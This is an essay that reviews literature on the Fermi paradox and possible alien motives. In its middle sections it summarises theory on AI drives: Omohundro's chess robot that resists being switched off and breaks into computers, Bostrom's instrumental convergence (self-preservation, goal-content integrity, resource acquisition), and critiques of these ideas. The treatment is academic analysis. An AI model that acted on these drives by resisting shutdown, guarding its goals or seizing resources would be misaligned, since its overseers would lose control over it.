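If grabby civilizations fill the universe, we might expect most people who ever live to belong to one. Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, asks why we are not in one. The objection relies on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. On this rule, humanity's early date is surprising because most observers should live later, around long-lived red dwarf stars. Grabby aliens remove those later observers but replace them with a huge population of their own, and it is just as surprising that we are not part of that population.

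One reply is to sample only from civilizations that began on their own planet and have not yet expanded. Barta objects that this choice looks arbitrary. If we can exclude grabby aliens because we know we are not grabby, we could also exclude the inhabitants of red dwarf systems because we know we orbit a yellow star, and then our early date would need no explanation.

The reply is better than Barta allows. Hanson and colleagues ask when independent civilizations begin, so they count each civilization once, however many people it later contains. A botanist studying when seeds germinate would likewise count each seed once, whatever the size of the tree. Still, someone who thinks we should treat ourselves as random individuals, rather than as members of a random civilization, has no reason to count this way. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from humanity's early date, but it does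 not show that expanding civilizations are impossible or that they would fail to take over most of space.

Barta also considers that grabby civilizations may contain few or no observers. Automated probes might expand without passengers, or the expanders might behave intelligently without being conscious. In either case, most observers could still live on planets like ours. Barta finds an expanding civilization without inhabitants implausible, since even a very low birth rate would eventually produce an enormous population.

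The physicist Ken Olum argued that we should expect to find ourselves in a civilization the size of a galaxy. Gato-Rivera replied in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* that we might be inside one without knowing it. In this proposal, we are far less advanced than typical observers, and advanced civilizations camouflage their planets for security.

### Selection for concealment

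The physicist Adrian Kent thought concealment could become common even if few civilizations chose it. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, written in 2005, Kent (2011) hypothesizes that life has evolved often and that species from different planets have met fairly often. If those meetings frequently ended with one side extinct or permanently subdued, the remaining species would mostly be ones that others had failed to notice.

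On Earth, many successful species live in full view of their competitors. Kent argues that space may be different because habitable planets are few and far apart. Finding one might be very hard unless its inhabitants reveal themselves, so the safest way to deal with stronger competitors would be to avoid their notice. Some species might hide out of fear. Others might survive because they lacked the curiosity to explore or took a form that nobody else recognized as life.

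For quiet species, what Kent calls evolutionary selection is mostly survivorship, because they stay at home and so don't spread their quietness to new worlds. The selection comes entirely from attacks on conspicuous species, which must happen quickly to keep visible civilizations rare. If one conspicuous civilization appears in the Galaxy every 10,000 years and lasts 1,000 years before being destroyed, an average of 0.1 are visible at any time, compared with 100 if each lasts a million years.

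Kent also raises an objection to his own proposal. An attack may reveal the attacker, because when a conspicuous civilization falls silent, distant observers have reason to suspect that another civilization was responsible. Fear of exposure could then deter all attacks, and conspicuous civilizations would survive. Kent replies that conspicuousness need not always be fatal. Some species might attack at once, others might watch for a long time, and others might never leave home. He hypothesizes only that such a mixture would greatly reduce the number of conspicuous civilizations.

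In Kent's account the surviving civilizations hide, while in Hanson's they spread, and the two outcomes are hard to combine. A single attack may destroy a civilization on one planet but probably not one on a thousand planets, and it would reveal the attackers to the survivors. Concealment therefore wins only if hunters stop every civilization that tries to expand before it grows large. Kent recognizes a version of this problem when he asks why a predator that defeated another would not itself have come to dominate. One possible answer is that it does dominate but stays hidden, though it would then have to give up the growth that keeps Hanson's settlers ahead.

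### Small civilizations left in the gaps

Even a dominant civilization might not occupy everything. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer, 2024) simulates a galaxy with 200 habitable planets. Equations for population, environment and technology determine how each inhabited planet develops. Once a planet has enough people and technology, its inhabitants send an expedition to the nearest neighbouring planet, which may already belong to another civilization.

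The simulation settles these conflicts with Lanchester's equations, in which each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the opposing army's size multiplied by that opposing army's effectiveness. The side with the larger effectiveness × size² wins. In one of the paper's examples, 3,000 soldiers with an effectiveness of 0.1 lose to 2,000 with an effectiveness of 0.3, because 0.1 × 3,000² is 900,000 and 0.3 × 2,000² is 1,200,000.

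When each planet could send out fewer than three colonies, civilizations died out or stalled. With a limit of three or more, they could spread through the galaxy, but often lost many of their planets afterwards and left large areas empty. One civilization could hold the whole galaxy indefinitely only when there was no limit.

In the runs with two civilizations, each took about half the galaxy if they began at similar times. If one began earlier, it either wiped out the other or left it with a few planets. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer take the small survivors as support for the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations know about younger ones and choose to leave them alone. They conclude that intelligent species may already know about us and not be interested.

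The simulation does not support that conclusion. The small civilization survived because the large one's planets had used up their colonization attempts, or because the planets near them were already settled or unsuitable. The model does not represent attitudes towards neighbours, so a large civilization that would have attacked with one more expedition produces the same result as one that had decided to be kind. Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer suggest that the limit on colonies might reflect high costs or a lack of motivation, but that would be a lack of motivation to expand at all. The gaps might also not last, because if some colonies had a higher limit and passed it on to their daughter colonies, they would tend to fill the gaps, as in Hanson's race.

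### Would the survivors be machines?

Another claim is that the survivors would mostly be machines. Machines can travel without a fragile living crew, as in Tipler's argument, and they might outlive the species that built them. If civilizations spend a few centuries as biological societies with radio and then millions of years as machines, almost any civilization we met would be in its machine stage.

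The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion from forecasts about AI on Earth. In these forecasts, larger versions of the specialized AI systems of the time lead to "seed AI", which can improve its own design. Each improvement speeds up the next until the system becomes superintelligent. Within forty years of reaching that level, it becomes a singleton, a single agency with the final say over everything in its world, and after perhaps millions of years it spreads through the Galaxy. If Earth is not special, the same should happen elsewhere, and some other civilizations may have begun hundreds of millions of years before us.

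Naudé justifies the last step with the Copernican principle, which holds that we should not assume our position in the universe is special. The principle is most useful for facts we have already observed about ourselves, but a galactic AI descended from humanity is a prediction. Assuming that Earth is typical cannot make that prediction more reliable, and it extends any mistake in it to every other planet. If each of the four transitions in the sequence has an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Adding a billion civilizations does not make a galactic AI more likely if one transition fails on Earth because it is impossible anywhere.

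Our path may also be unusual even if the forecast is right for Earth. Hanson and colleagues stress that advanced life might arise in many environments, including planets covered by oceans. An intelligent underwater species might never use fire or smelt metal, and so never build a computer. They also argue that humanity appears early unless something like grabby aliens imposes a deadline, which makes it harder to treat our circumstances as typical in every respect.

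A better argument for machine survivors works even if our path is atypical. Suppose only one civilization in a thousand builds machines that can live in space, and the rest remain on their home planets. The civilizations that spread to other stars would then be almost entirely machines, and so would the ones that others were likely to meet. This holds only if biological creatures can't keep up, which is plausible given the hardships of interstellar travel but not certain.

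We could not infer an agent's final goals from the fact that it is a machine. It might faithfully follow its builders' instructions, or it might have replaced its builders against their will. Naudé adds that natural selection may favour civilizations that expand, but a singleton that kept all its parts working to one plan would prevent selection among them. It would still compete with other civilizations, but within its own territory its goals would come from how it began rather than from a long struggle among its colonies.

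### Behaviour and attitude

Selection acts only on behaviour that affects how long a civilization lasts or how far it spreads. Its treatment of a species confined to one planet may make almost no difference to either. Suppose one usable star system in a million is inhabited, and an expanding civilization leaves those systems alone. If this reduces its growth by a millionth in each generation, then after a thousand generations it is only about 0.1% smaller than a rival that takes every system. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that grabby civilizations might let others arise inside their territory.

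Selection gives us no grounds to expect mercy, because an expander that never thought about the inhabitants of the places it reached would do just as well as one that protected them. The pressure against sparing us would be stronger if humanity were about to expand, since the expander could then lose a whole region to us. Agents with very different final goals might care about that loss, but they could respond by attacking, bargaining or agreeing on a border.

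A person deciding whether to broadcast may need to know only how other intelligences behave. If something destroys every civilization that transmits, it is dangerous whether it acts from fear, hatred or instructions its makers left behind. Motive matters when humanity considers an alternative to hiding, such as promising peace. But humanity cannot infer the motive from selection, because a frightened agent and a machine following old instructions could both have survived the same history by destroying every transmitter they found.

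## How motives are assigned to an unknown intelligence

We can infer little about what an intelligence wants from the fact that it has survived for billions of years, so authors who need a motive must find another basis for it. Some start from the idea of an agent and ask what anything with goals would need. Others look at what powerful human societies have done to weaker ones. More cautious authors list the possible motives without saying which is most likely.

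People risk attributing their own motives to an intelligence very different from their own. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) repeats an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazines, whose covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant insect would too.

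### Omohundro's basic drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

A system that pursues a goal has reason to understand how it works and to improve itself. Omohundro expects that as it improves, it will express its goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the system can compare outcomes consistently. It will then protect the function from modification and whatever it uses to measure success from corruption. It will also try to avoid being harmed, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

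A robot built only to play chess would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could play no more chess once it was off. It would also have a reason to break into other people's computers, because it could play better with more computing power and nothing in its goal rules this out. The designers might never have imagined either behaviour.

Some goals would not produce these drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. The claim therefore applies to most goals rather than all, and much of the later dispute is about what "most" means when nobody knows how an agent got its goals.

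### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom developed these ideas into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine might, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

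If the thesis is right, we cannot assume, as Papagiannis did, that an old and brilliant civilization must be kind. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in the framework from four directions. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If such truths exist, and if understanding them is enough to make an agent act on them, a sufficiently intelligent agent might become good. Bostrom had already answered that an agent could be superb at planning but unable to grasp moral truths, or could have other desires strong enough to override them.

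The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which are common. *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form* defends the narrower claim that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. But those goals need not be equally likely, and an evolved species doesn't get its goals from a designer. A machine need not care about food, injury, predators or offspring, but Bostrom thinks it would be unsurprising if intelligent aliens did.

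The instrumental convergence thesis is what makes prediction possible despite this variety. It holds that some things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later.
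- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning usually leads to better plans.
- Technological perfection: better technology gets more of what the agent wants from the same inputs.
- Resource acquisition: matter, energy and time are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom also describes two other ways to predict a superintelligence's behaviour. If we know what its designers wanted and trust their skill, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If somebody copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. Neither method works for an unobserved intelligence of unknown origin, which is why these arguments rely so heavily on instrumental convergence.

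*Instrumental convergence*, a page on the LessWrong forum, illustrates the method with a huge alien structure full of pipes and superconducting cables. An explorer who didn't know what the structure was for could still guess that somebody built it, because moving materials and power efficiently is useful for making almost anything. The explorer can examine the structure, but someone writing about why we have detected no signals from aliens has to predict what aliens would build without having seen any of it.

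Bostrom thinks instrumental convergence can lead even an agent with modest aims to expand. A superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use matter from other stars to build defences around the planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. Expanding with self-copying probes takes so few resources that even a small benefit would justify it.

His argument is about an agent with no serious rivals. He says that if the agent is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". Most arguments about hostile aliens concern agents in this position.

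### What three agents would do about Earth

Suppose three hypothetical machine intelligences each have probes in the solar system and the means to destroy humanity. The Calculator wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible. The Caretaker wants a monument on its home planet to stand for as long as possible. The Naturalist wants a complete record of how living things behave.

Let p be the chance that humanity will one day damage the agent's project, and L the loss if that happens. Let M be the value of the extra matter and energy the agent would get by destroying us, V the value to it of keeping us alive, and C the cost of the attack, including the risk of revealing itself to others. If its only options are to destroy us or leave us alone, it will destroy us when

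pL + M > V + C.

The Calculator has no use for living humans, so V is close to zero. The Earth contains about 1/450 of the mass of the planets and receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the Calculator could leave us alone, take almost everything else in the solar system, and lose very little. But it wants as many digits as possible, so it would destroy us for our matter if C were smaller than the tiny gain from doing so.

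The Caretaker doesn't need our matter, since it can get building material from stars nearer home. It might care a great deal about p, because losing the monument would mean losing everything it values. But an attack makes sense only if it lowers the total risk to the monument. If an explosion in the solar system could draw a stronger rival's attention, the Caretaker might prefer to leave a few probes on watch.

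The Naturalist would want to keep the Earth's life going, so V is large, but that does not guarantee our safety. If humans were driving thousands of species to extinction, the Naturalist might remove us to protect the other life it studies. It might also lose interest once its record was complete.

Instrumental convergence gives all three agents a reason to care about threats and resources. Hostility follows only if we are a real threat, our matter is worth taking, or sparing us would hinder the agent's goals more than help them, and the thesis does not establish any of these conditions. The agents may also have options between attacking us and ignoring us. An agent that feared our expansion could destroy every starship we launched and otherwise leave us in peace. That would still be hostile, and perhaps an existential catastrophe, but it would not kill everyone.

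### Wanting power and seeking it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power, technology or resources would be valuable for an agent to have with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Only the second claim allows us to predict behaviour. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

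To test that claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. Sia's desire function assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, representing how much Sia likes it. Gallow treats these numbers as independent random draws with the same average, then asks which choices a rational Sia would make.

In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. With three or more options, some biases appear. Suppose one of them leads to a known outcome and another could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. The value of the first is a single random number, while the value of the second is an average of four. Averages tend to fall near the middle, so the act with the known outcome is more likely to be Sia's favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. Gallow measures how certain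 an act's outcome is by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible outcomes, which is 1 for the first act and 0.5 for the second.

Sia also tends to prefer acts that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, she'll wait nine times in ten, because the prize she wants most is probably one of the nine. But this tendency can also lead her to risk her survival. In Gallow's version of Russian roulette, each survivor chooses whether to play again. All else equal, a Sia who makes a plan and sticks to it is more likely to play than to take the safe option and end the game, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

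The third bias is towards keeping her desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep them and later choose between prizes A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. Keeping them lets her get whichever of two outcomes she now prefers, while changing them leads to a third outcome, getting A with different desires. If we have no idea how she ranks the three, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one she can reach by keeping her desires.

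Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology, and concludes that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports the idea that a superintelligence would probably cause an existential catastrophe. But Gallow also proves that when Sia, the hypothetical superintelligence, has n options, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. With four options, that minimum is 12.5%, which is alarming if one of them is to destroy humanity. The calculation shows only that we have no special reason to expect that option.

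A defender of convergence can object to Gallow's use of random desires. The method assigns separate random values even to two worlds that differ in a single detail, so it includes a vast number of desires with no pattern. Goals that people can describe in a sentence usually have a pattern. Anyone who wants more digits of pi, more children or a safer monument can generally do better with more resources. If real agents mostly have goals like these, Bostrom's list is a better guide than random sampling. Gallow replies that we would then need evidence about the desires real agents have, and calls for empirical work on AI systems. Researchers cannot do the same work on alien civilizations because none has been found.

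Other philosophers have disputed different steps. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that AI systems will seek power because power is valuable to many kinds of agent. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we also need to specify what the act is being compared with. Seizing the Earth might help the Calculator compared with doing nothing but hinder it compared with using a nearer, empty planet. Sharadin examines accounts based on probability and on how well an act fits a goal, and finds that neither supports the dangerous version of convergence.

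Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the necessary means to any goal it has. Once the chess robot has erased its desire to play chess, not playing no longer frustrates any of its goals. But the robot still has the goal while it is deciding whether to erase it, and it can foresee that it will play fewer games afterwards. The argument is more persuasive when goals drift gradually and there is no single moment of decision. The goals of a machine that is millions of years old might have drifted in this way, and its builders' goals would then be a poor guide to its current ones.

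An agent might also want power without wanting it enough to destroy others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. This is a fair objection to anyone who infers extinction directly from power-seeking, but it is less reassuring about the Calculator, which gives our welfare no weight.

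### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane applies instrumental convergence to extraterrestrial civilizations. He counts something as a civilization only if it can respond to its surroundings as a unit, act with apparent purpose and reason well in many kinds of situation. It might be a society of organisms, a machine or a mixture of the two. He argues that we can know nothing about its ultimate goals but can expect it to preserve itself and acquire resources. When predicting its behaviour, he treats these as its only goals. He uses human behaviour to check his conclusions but tries not to base them on it, to avoid assuming that an opponent thinks as you do, which intelligence analysts call the mirror image fallacy.

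Lane expects other civilizations to be the most serious danger to an advanced one. A civilization that can outlast its star also has to plan far ahead, so a threat a million years away might concern it as much as a threat a century away concerns us. Because it can never be certain what future science will allow, it can't be sure a primitive neighbour will stay harmless. Even a weak neighbour might reveal the civilization's location to a stronger one. Lane therefore accepts the novelist Liu Cixin's dark forest argument for hiding and striking first.

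Lane doubts that an advanced civilization would come for our metals or water, because carrying matter between stars takes more resources than producing the same goods at home. Information is easier to send, and another planet has a great deal of it. Lane gives the example of Velcro, which George de Mestral invented after burdock seeds stuck to his socks and coat. A civilization on a planet without hooked seeds might never think of it. Earth's biology, music and history could interest even a far more advanced civilization, and Earth would keep producing new material.

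Lane imagines two groups within the civilization working together to search for others. Defenders care most about survival and Explorers care most about knowledge, but both would agree to watch secretly. Self-copying probes would spread through the Galaxy, and some would then move closer to promising planets. If a planet posed no immediate danger, the probes would keep watching it for as long as this was safe. If its inhabitants advanced too far, the danger would outweigh the value of the information and the probes would destroy them.

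Lane's claim that an unknown intelligence would value information is open to question. Bostrom notes that in standard models, information has no value to an agent that knows the information will never affect a decision, and he sees no general reason for an agent to value knowledge for its own sake. Lane can answer that nobody knows in advance which discoveries will be useful. That is a good reason to copy whatever is easy to collect, but it may not justify leaving a potential enemy alive for thousands of years. Lane also argues that complex systems need curiosity, and his evidence comes from humans and other animals on Earth.

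Lane and Bostrom start from the same instrumental goals but reach opposite conclusions about expansion. Bostrom's superintelligence spreads in every direction because self-copying probes let it reach distant resources with little effort, and it can use those resources where they are. Lane's civilization has little need for distant matter and thinks that a hundred colonies would make it a hundred times easier to find. Both derivations are reasonable given their assumptions. They differ on how much effort expansion takes and how dangerous rivals are, and reasoning about agency alone can't settle either question.

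Lane argues that if his hypothesis is true and such a civilization is already here, it should avoid cities, rarely return to the same visible place and spend as little time as possible where people can see it. He proposes testing this by ranking reports of unidentified objects by how hard they are to explain, then checking whether the hardest cases show this behaviour. But brief sightings by a few people in remote places are hard to explain anyway, because investigators have so little evidence, so the correlation could easily appear without any aliens.

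A theory of what aliens want can also make a single sighting much more convincing, by raising the belief in alien visitors that someone starts with. His example is a well-attested sighting with a 5% chance of being a false positive, and he supposes a 50% chance of such evidence if aliens are here. Someone who began with a 1% belief in alien visitors should raise it to 9.2%, while someone who began at 10% should raise it to 52.6%.

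### Analogies with human conquest

The physicist Stephen Hawking warned in a 2010 television series that a visit from aliens might turn out like Columbus's arrival in the Americas, which went badly for the people already living there. He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and went looking for other planets to conquer.

The geographer Jared Diamond had made a similar comparison in *The Third Chimpanzee* (1991). In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message describing humans and their planet. Diamond compared the astronomers to the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who told his Spanish captors about the wealth of his capital and gave them guides for the journey. He also pointed to our treatment of chimpanzees, the nearest thing we have to a less advanced intelligent species. Humans have shot them, caged them, experimented on them and destroyed their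 forests.

These comparisons draw on real events, so they can show how a powerful group behaves when nobody can stop it, which reasoning from agency alone can overlook. But it is hard to decide which features of the history apply in space. The Spanish wanted gold, land and labour, and could ship the gold home at a profit. Lane identifies three motives behind large colonial programmes: material resources, the power and security of the home country, and the removal of unwanted people. He doubts that any of them would justify the cost of interstellar colonisation. The conquest of the Americas also depended heavily on disease, which spread because the invaders and their victims belonged to the same species.

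A supporter of the analogy could give up the claim about motive and argue instead that a large enough difference in power is dangerous whatever the stronger side wants. Traders, missionaries, soldiers and settlers arrived in the Americas with different aims, and the people who lived there suffered from all of them. This argument is more modest and probably better, but in all the evidence the stronger side was human, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the difference in power and how much from human nature. This is true even of Diamond's chimpanzee example, which is useful because the weaker side is not human. Adding more human invasions does not solve the problem, even if they are used to produce a numerical estimate, as Alberto Caballero has done.

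### Listing motives without ranking them

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) considers a range of motives rather than assuming one. It sorts possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and divides the harmful ones by whether the aliens intend the harm. Accidental harm might come from a disease, an invasive species or dangerous information.

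"Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?" divides intentional harm by what the aliens value. Selfish aliens care only about themselves, and might attack to take our resources or remove a threat. Universalist aliens value certain things, such as life, happiness or ecosystems, wherever they occur, and give their own no special weight. They could still decide that the universe would contain more of what they value without us. Aliens who valued ecosystems might destroy humanity to save the rest of life on Earth, as the Naturalist might.

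The distinction affects what humanity could do. Selfish aliens might leave us alone if attacking us would harm them more than it helped them. Universalists might accept heavy losses for a cause, so deterrence could fail, but they might also change their minds if we stopped doing whatever offended them. Many humans could share some of their values. A berserker built to end suffering would be a universalist.

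A list like this helps prevent people from mistaking the first motive they thought of for the only one possible. But counting six harmful scenarios and three beneficial ones reveals nothing about the odds, because anyone can increase either number by splitting a scenario in two. Deciding whether to transmit still requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

### Norms among advanced civilizations

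In the arguments so far, each civilization acts on its own goals. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in note form, Bostrom (2024) considers whether something like law or custom might restrain them. His "cosmic host" is whatever being or beings dominate at the largest scale. It could include galaxy-sized civilizations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation that we live in, or a god. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite. He also thinks the host may have norms for its members.

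Bostrom suggests that advanced civilizations might come to share values, either because enlightened beings reach the same conclusions or because certain kinds of society attract all the others. This fits poorly with the spirit of the orthogonality thesis, but the two are logically compatible, because a mind could in principle have any goal even if the processes that produce real minds lead to only a few.

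Norms might also arise among agents whose goals remain different. Civilizations that met could develop rules as human societies do. Civilizations too far apart to meet might predict one another's behaviour and cooperate with the kinds of agent they expected to cooperate in return. Bostrom compares conflicts within the host to a war between two countries that would both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. An agent that cared nothing for us could then leave us alone because it would lose by breaking the rules. In the inequality above, norms would increase C.

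This would protect humanity only if the norms favoured us, and Bostrom does not promise that they would. He mentions that the host might weight votes by population, energy, computing power or seniority, and humanity would do badly under most of these systems. He thinks we might have moral and prudential reasons to respect the norms anyway, and recommends humility towards beings that probably know far more than we do.

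*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the proposal depends on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AI would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would think alike. The objection is strongest against cooperation between civilizations that never meet. Cooperating with an unseen agent by predicting its choices requires a good idea of its motives, so norms based on such cooperation cannot replace that knowledge. Physical enforcement would work better, but the enforcers would have to be able to reach us, which brings back the problems with Sagan and Newman's proposal.

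### Detail and probability

Adding detail to a story about motives usually makes it more convincing, but it cannot make it more probable. "A civilization might destroy us because it once trusted a younger species and lost its home world" is more convincing than "something might destroy us" because it gives a reason. But every world in which the detailed story is true is also a world in which something destroys us, so the detailed story is at most as probable as the vague one (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)).

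The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that even experts can mistakenly judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break in relations easier to imagine.

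Lane's account of Earth under observation requires that an advanced civilization exist in the Galaxy now, regard others as dangerous, want information more than matter, have found us, and prefer watching us to destroying us at once. If each of these five claims has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole account has about a 3% chance. At 90% each, it has a 59% chance. The number of claims therefore matters less than how probable each one is, and claims that support one another can be much more probable together than if they were independent. For instance, a civilization that feared others would have good reason to look for them.

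Defenders of the general worry can also point out that humanity is in danger if even one hostile story is true. If ten stories exclude one another and each has a 0.3% chance, there is a 3% chance that one of them is right. Instrumental convergence is meant to cover many such stories with a single claim that doesn't specify the final goal. Leaving out that detail makes the claim more probable, but it also removes most of the claim's power to predict what an agent would do about Earth.

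It is unfair to compare a detailed story of alien attack with a vague hope that aliens are friendly, without also detailing why they might not attack. For example, a frightened civilization might destroy every transmitter it detects, or it might not attack at all for fear of exposing itself.

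## From fear of others to striking first

An intelligence might attack humanity to get something it wants, such as matter, information or an end to suffering. The dark forest argument requires only one motive, the fear that others may attack. It predicts a first strike, meant to remove a possible future threat, against a civilization that has not attacked anyone.

### Liu's axioms and the rules of *The Killing Star*

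The argument gets its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). At the beginning, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests that a younger scholar, Luo Ji, should develop a science of "cosmic sociology" from two axioms:

1. Survival is the primary need of civilization.
2. Civilizations keep growing and expanding, but the total amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

She says he will also need two other ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion.

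The chain of suspicion begins when two civilizations learn of each other. Even if we are peaceful, the others cannot be sure of it. Even if they were sure, they could not tell whether we believed they were peaceful, and we might attack if we didn't. So each side has to worry about the other's fears. People on Earth can often settle such doubts by talking, but an exchange of messages between stars can take centuries.

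The technological explosion is the possibility that a civilization will advance very quickly compared with these delays. Humans took only about 250 years to get from the first practical steam engines to the first satellites. A civilization that looks harmless might therefore become dangerous before anyone could learn more about it.

Luo Ji concludes that every civilization should hide and should destroy any other it finds. He compares civilizations to armed hunters creeping through a dark forest. A hunter who meets someone cannot tell whether the stranger is dangerous, so he shoots.

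Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski had used similar reasoning in their novel *The Killing Star* (1995), in which aliens who have never spoken to humans kill almost everyone on Earth. The novel gives three rules for predicting how any alien species will behave. The species will value its own survival above ours. It will be tough, because passive species do not come to dominate their planets. And it will assume the same is true of us.

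The assumption about us plays the same role as Liu's chain of suspicion, because it makes each side afraid of the other's fear. The rule about toughness is weaker, because humans came to dominate the Earth partly by cooperating in large groups, and a species' success against other animals on its own planet is little evidence of how it would treat a distant civilization.

The aliens' weapons are missiles that travel at close to the speed of light. At 92% of light speed, each kilogram would hit with the energy of a 33-megaton bomb. A missile from 10 light years away would take 10.9 years to arrive, and the light from its launch would take 10 years, so the victims would have at most ten months' warning. If such weapons exist, anyone who waits for proof of an attack may be too late to respond.

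### What the axioms leave out

Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, turned Liu's argument into a mathematical model and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Ou found that the two axioms do not lead to the conclusion. Two civilizations could put survival above everything else, share a finite universe and still live in peace if any of the following were true:

- They can verify each other's intentions.
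- Somebody can enforce a treaty between them.
- Defence is so much easier than attack that first strikes almost never succeed.
- They can communicate quickly and deal with each other often, so that each has a reason to keep the other's trust.

Ou therefore adds five conditions:

1. No authority can enforce agreements between civilizations.
2. Nothing a civilization says reveals whether it is hostile, because a hostile one could send the same message.
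3. Messages travel no faster than light.
4. A civilization's power may grow enormously in the time it takes to exchange messages.
5. In at least some circumstances, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

Ou's calculations do not use Liu's axiom about finite matter. Ou suggests informally that competition for resources might make civilizations more likely to become dangerous, but the rest of the derivation works without scarcity. Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* identifies another unstated assumption, that civilizations are naturally hard to see.

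Several of Ou's conditions are open to dispute. A civilization might show its good intentions by making a sacrifice, such as giving away resources or disarming irreversibly. This would work if a peaceful civilization lost no more from the sacrifice than it gained from being trusted, and a hostile one lost at least as much as it gained. Ou leaves open whether anyone could do this across interstellar distances.

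Slow messages are also less of an obstacle to patient civilizations. Suppose that in each round, peace is worth 3 to each side, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 4, and a war is worth 0. If any attack leads to permanent war, peace is the better choice as long as the next round matters at least a quarter as much as this one, since (4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = 1/4. A civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year could keep the peace with neighbours up to 69 light years away. At 0.01% a year, the limit would be about 6,900 light years. But the victim must survive to fight back, so this deterrence works against raids but not against an attack that kills everyone.

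The possibility of sudden growth makes a first strike less reliable as well as more tempting. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and a missile at 90% of light speed takes another 111 years to get there. By then the target has had 211 years to develop, about the time between the Battle of Waterloo and today. If technology can advance unpredictably in that time, the attacker can't predict what defences the target will have when the missile arrives.

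### A game in which striking always pays

Naudé presents a simpler derivation, based on a 2020 article by Shehab Yasser. In this game, an advanced civilization unknown to Earth lives near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun. Earth chooses whether to broadcast or stay silent. If it broadcasts, the other civilization can reply, stay silent or strike. Both sides receive a payoff of zero unless the civilization strikes, which gives Earth a heavy loss and the civilization a positive payoff. Naudé describes this positive payoff as the value of averting possible future hostile action by Earth.

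We can solve the game by working backwards. The listener gets zero from replying or staying silent and a positive payoff from striking, so it strikes. Earth can predict this, so it stays silent.

In another version, the listener already knows about Earth and moves first. It can strike or do nothing, and if it does nothing, Earth has the same choice. Each side gains by destroying the other. Earth would therefore strike if it got the chance, and the listener strikes before Earth can. Naudé quotes Yasser's conclusion: "If a civilization can destroy another, it will".

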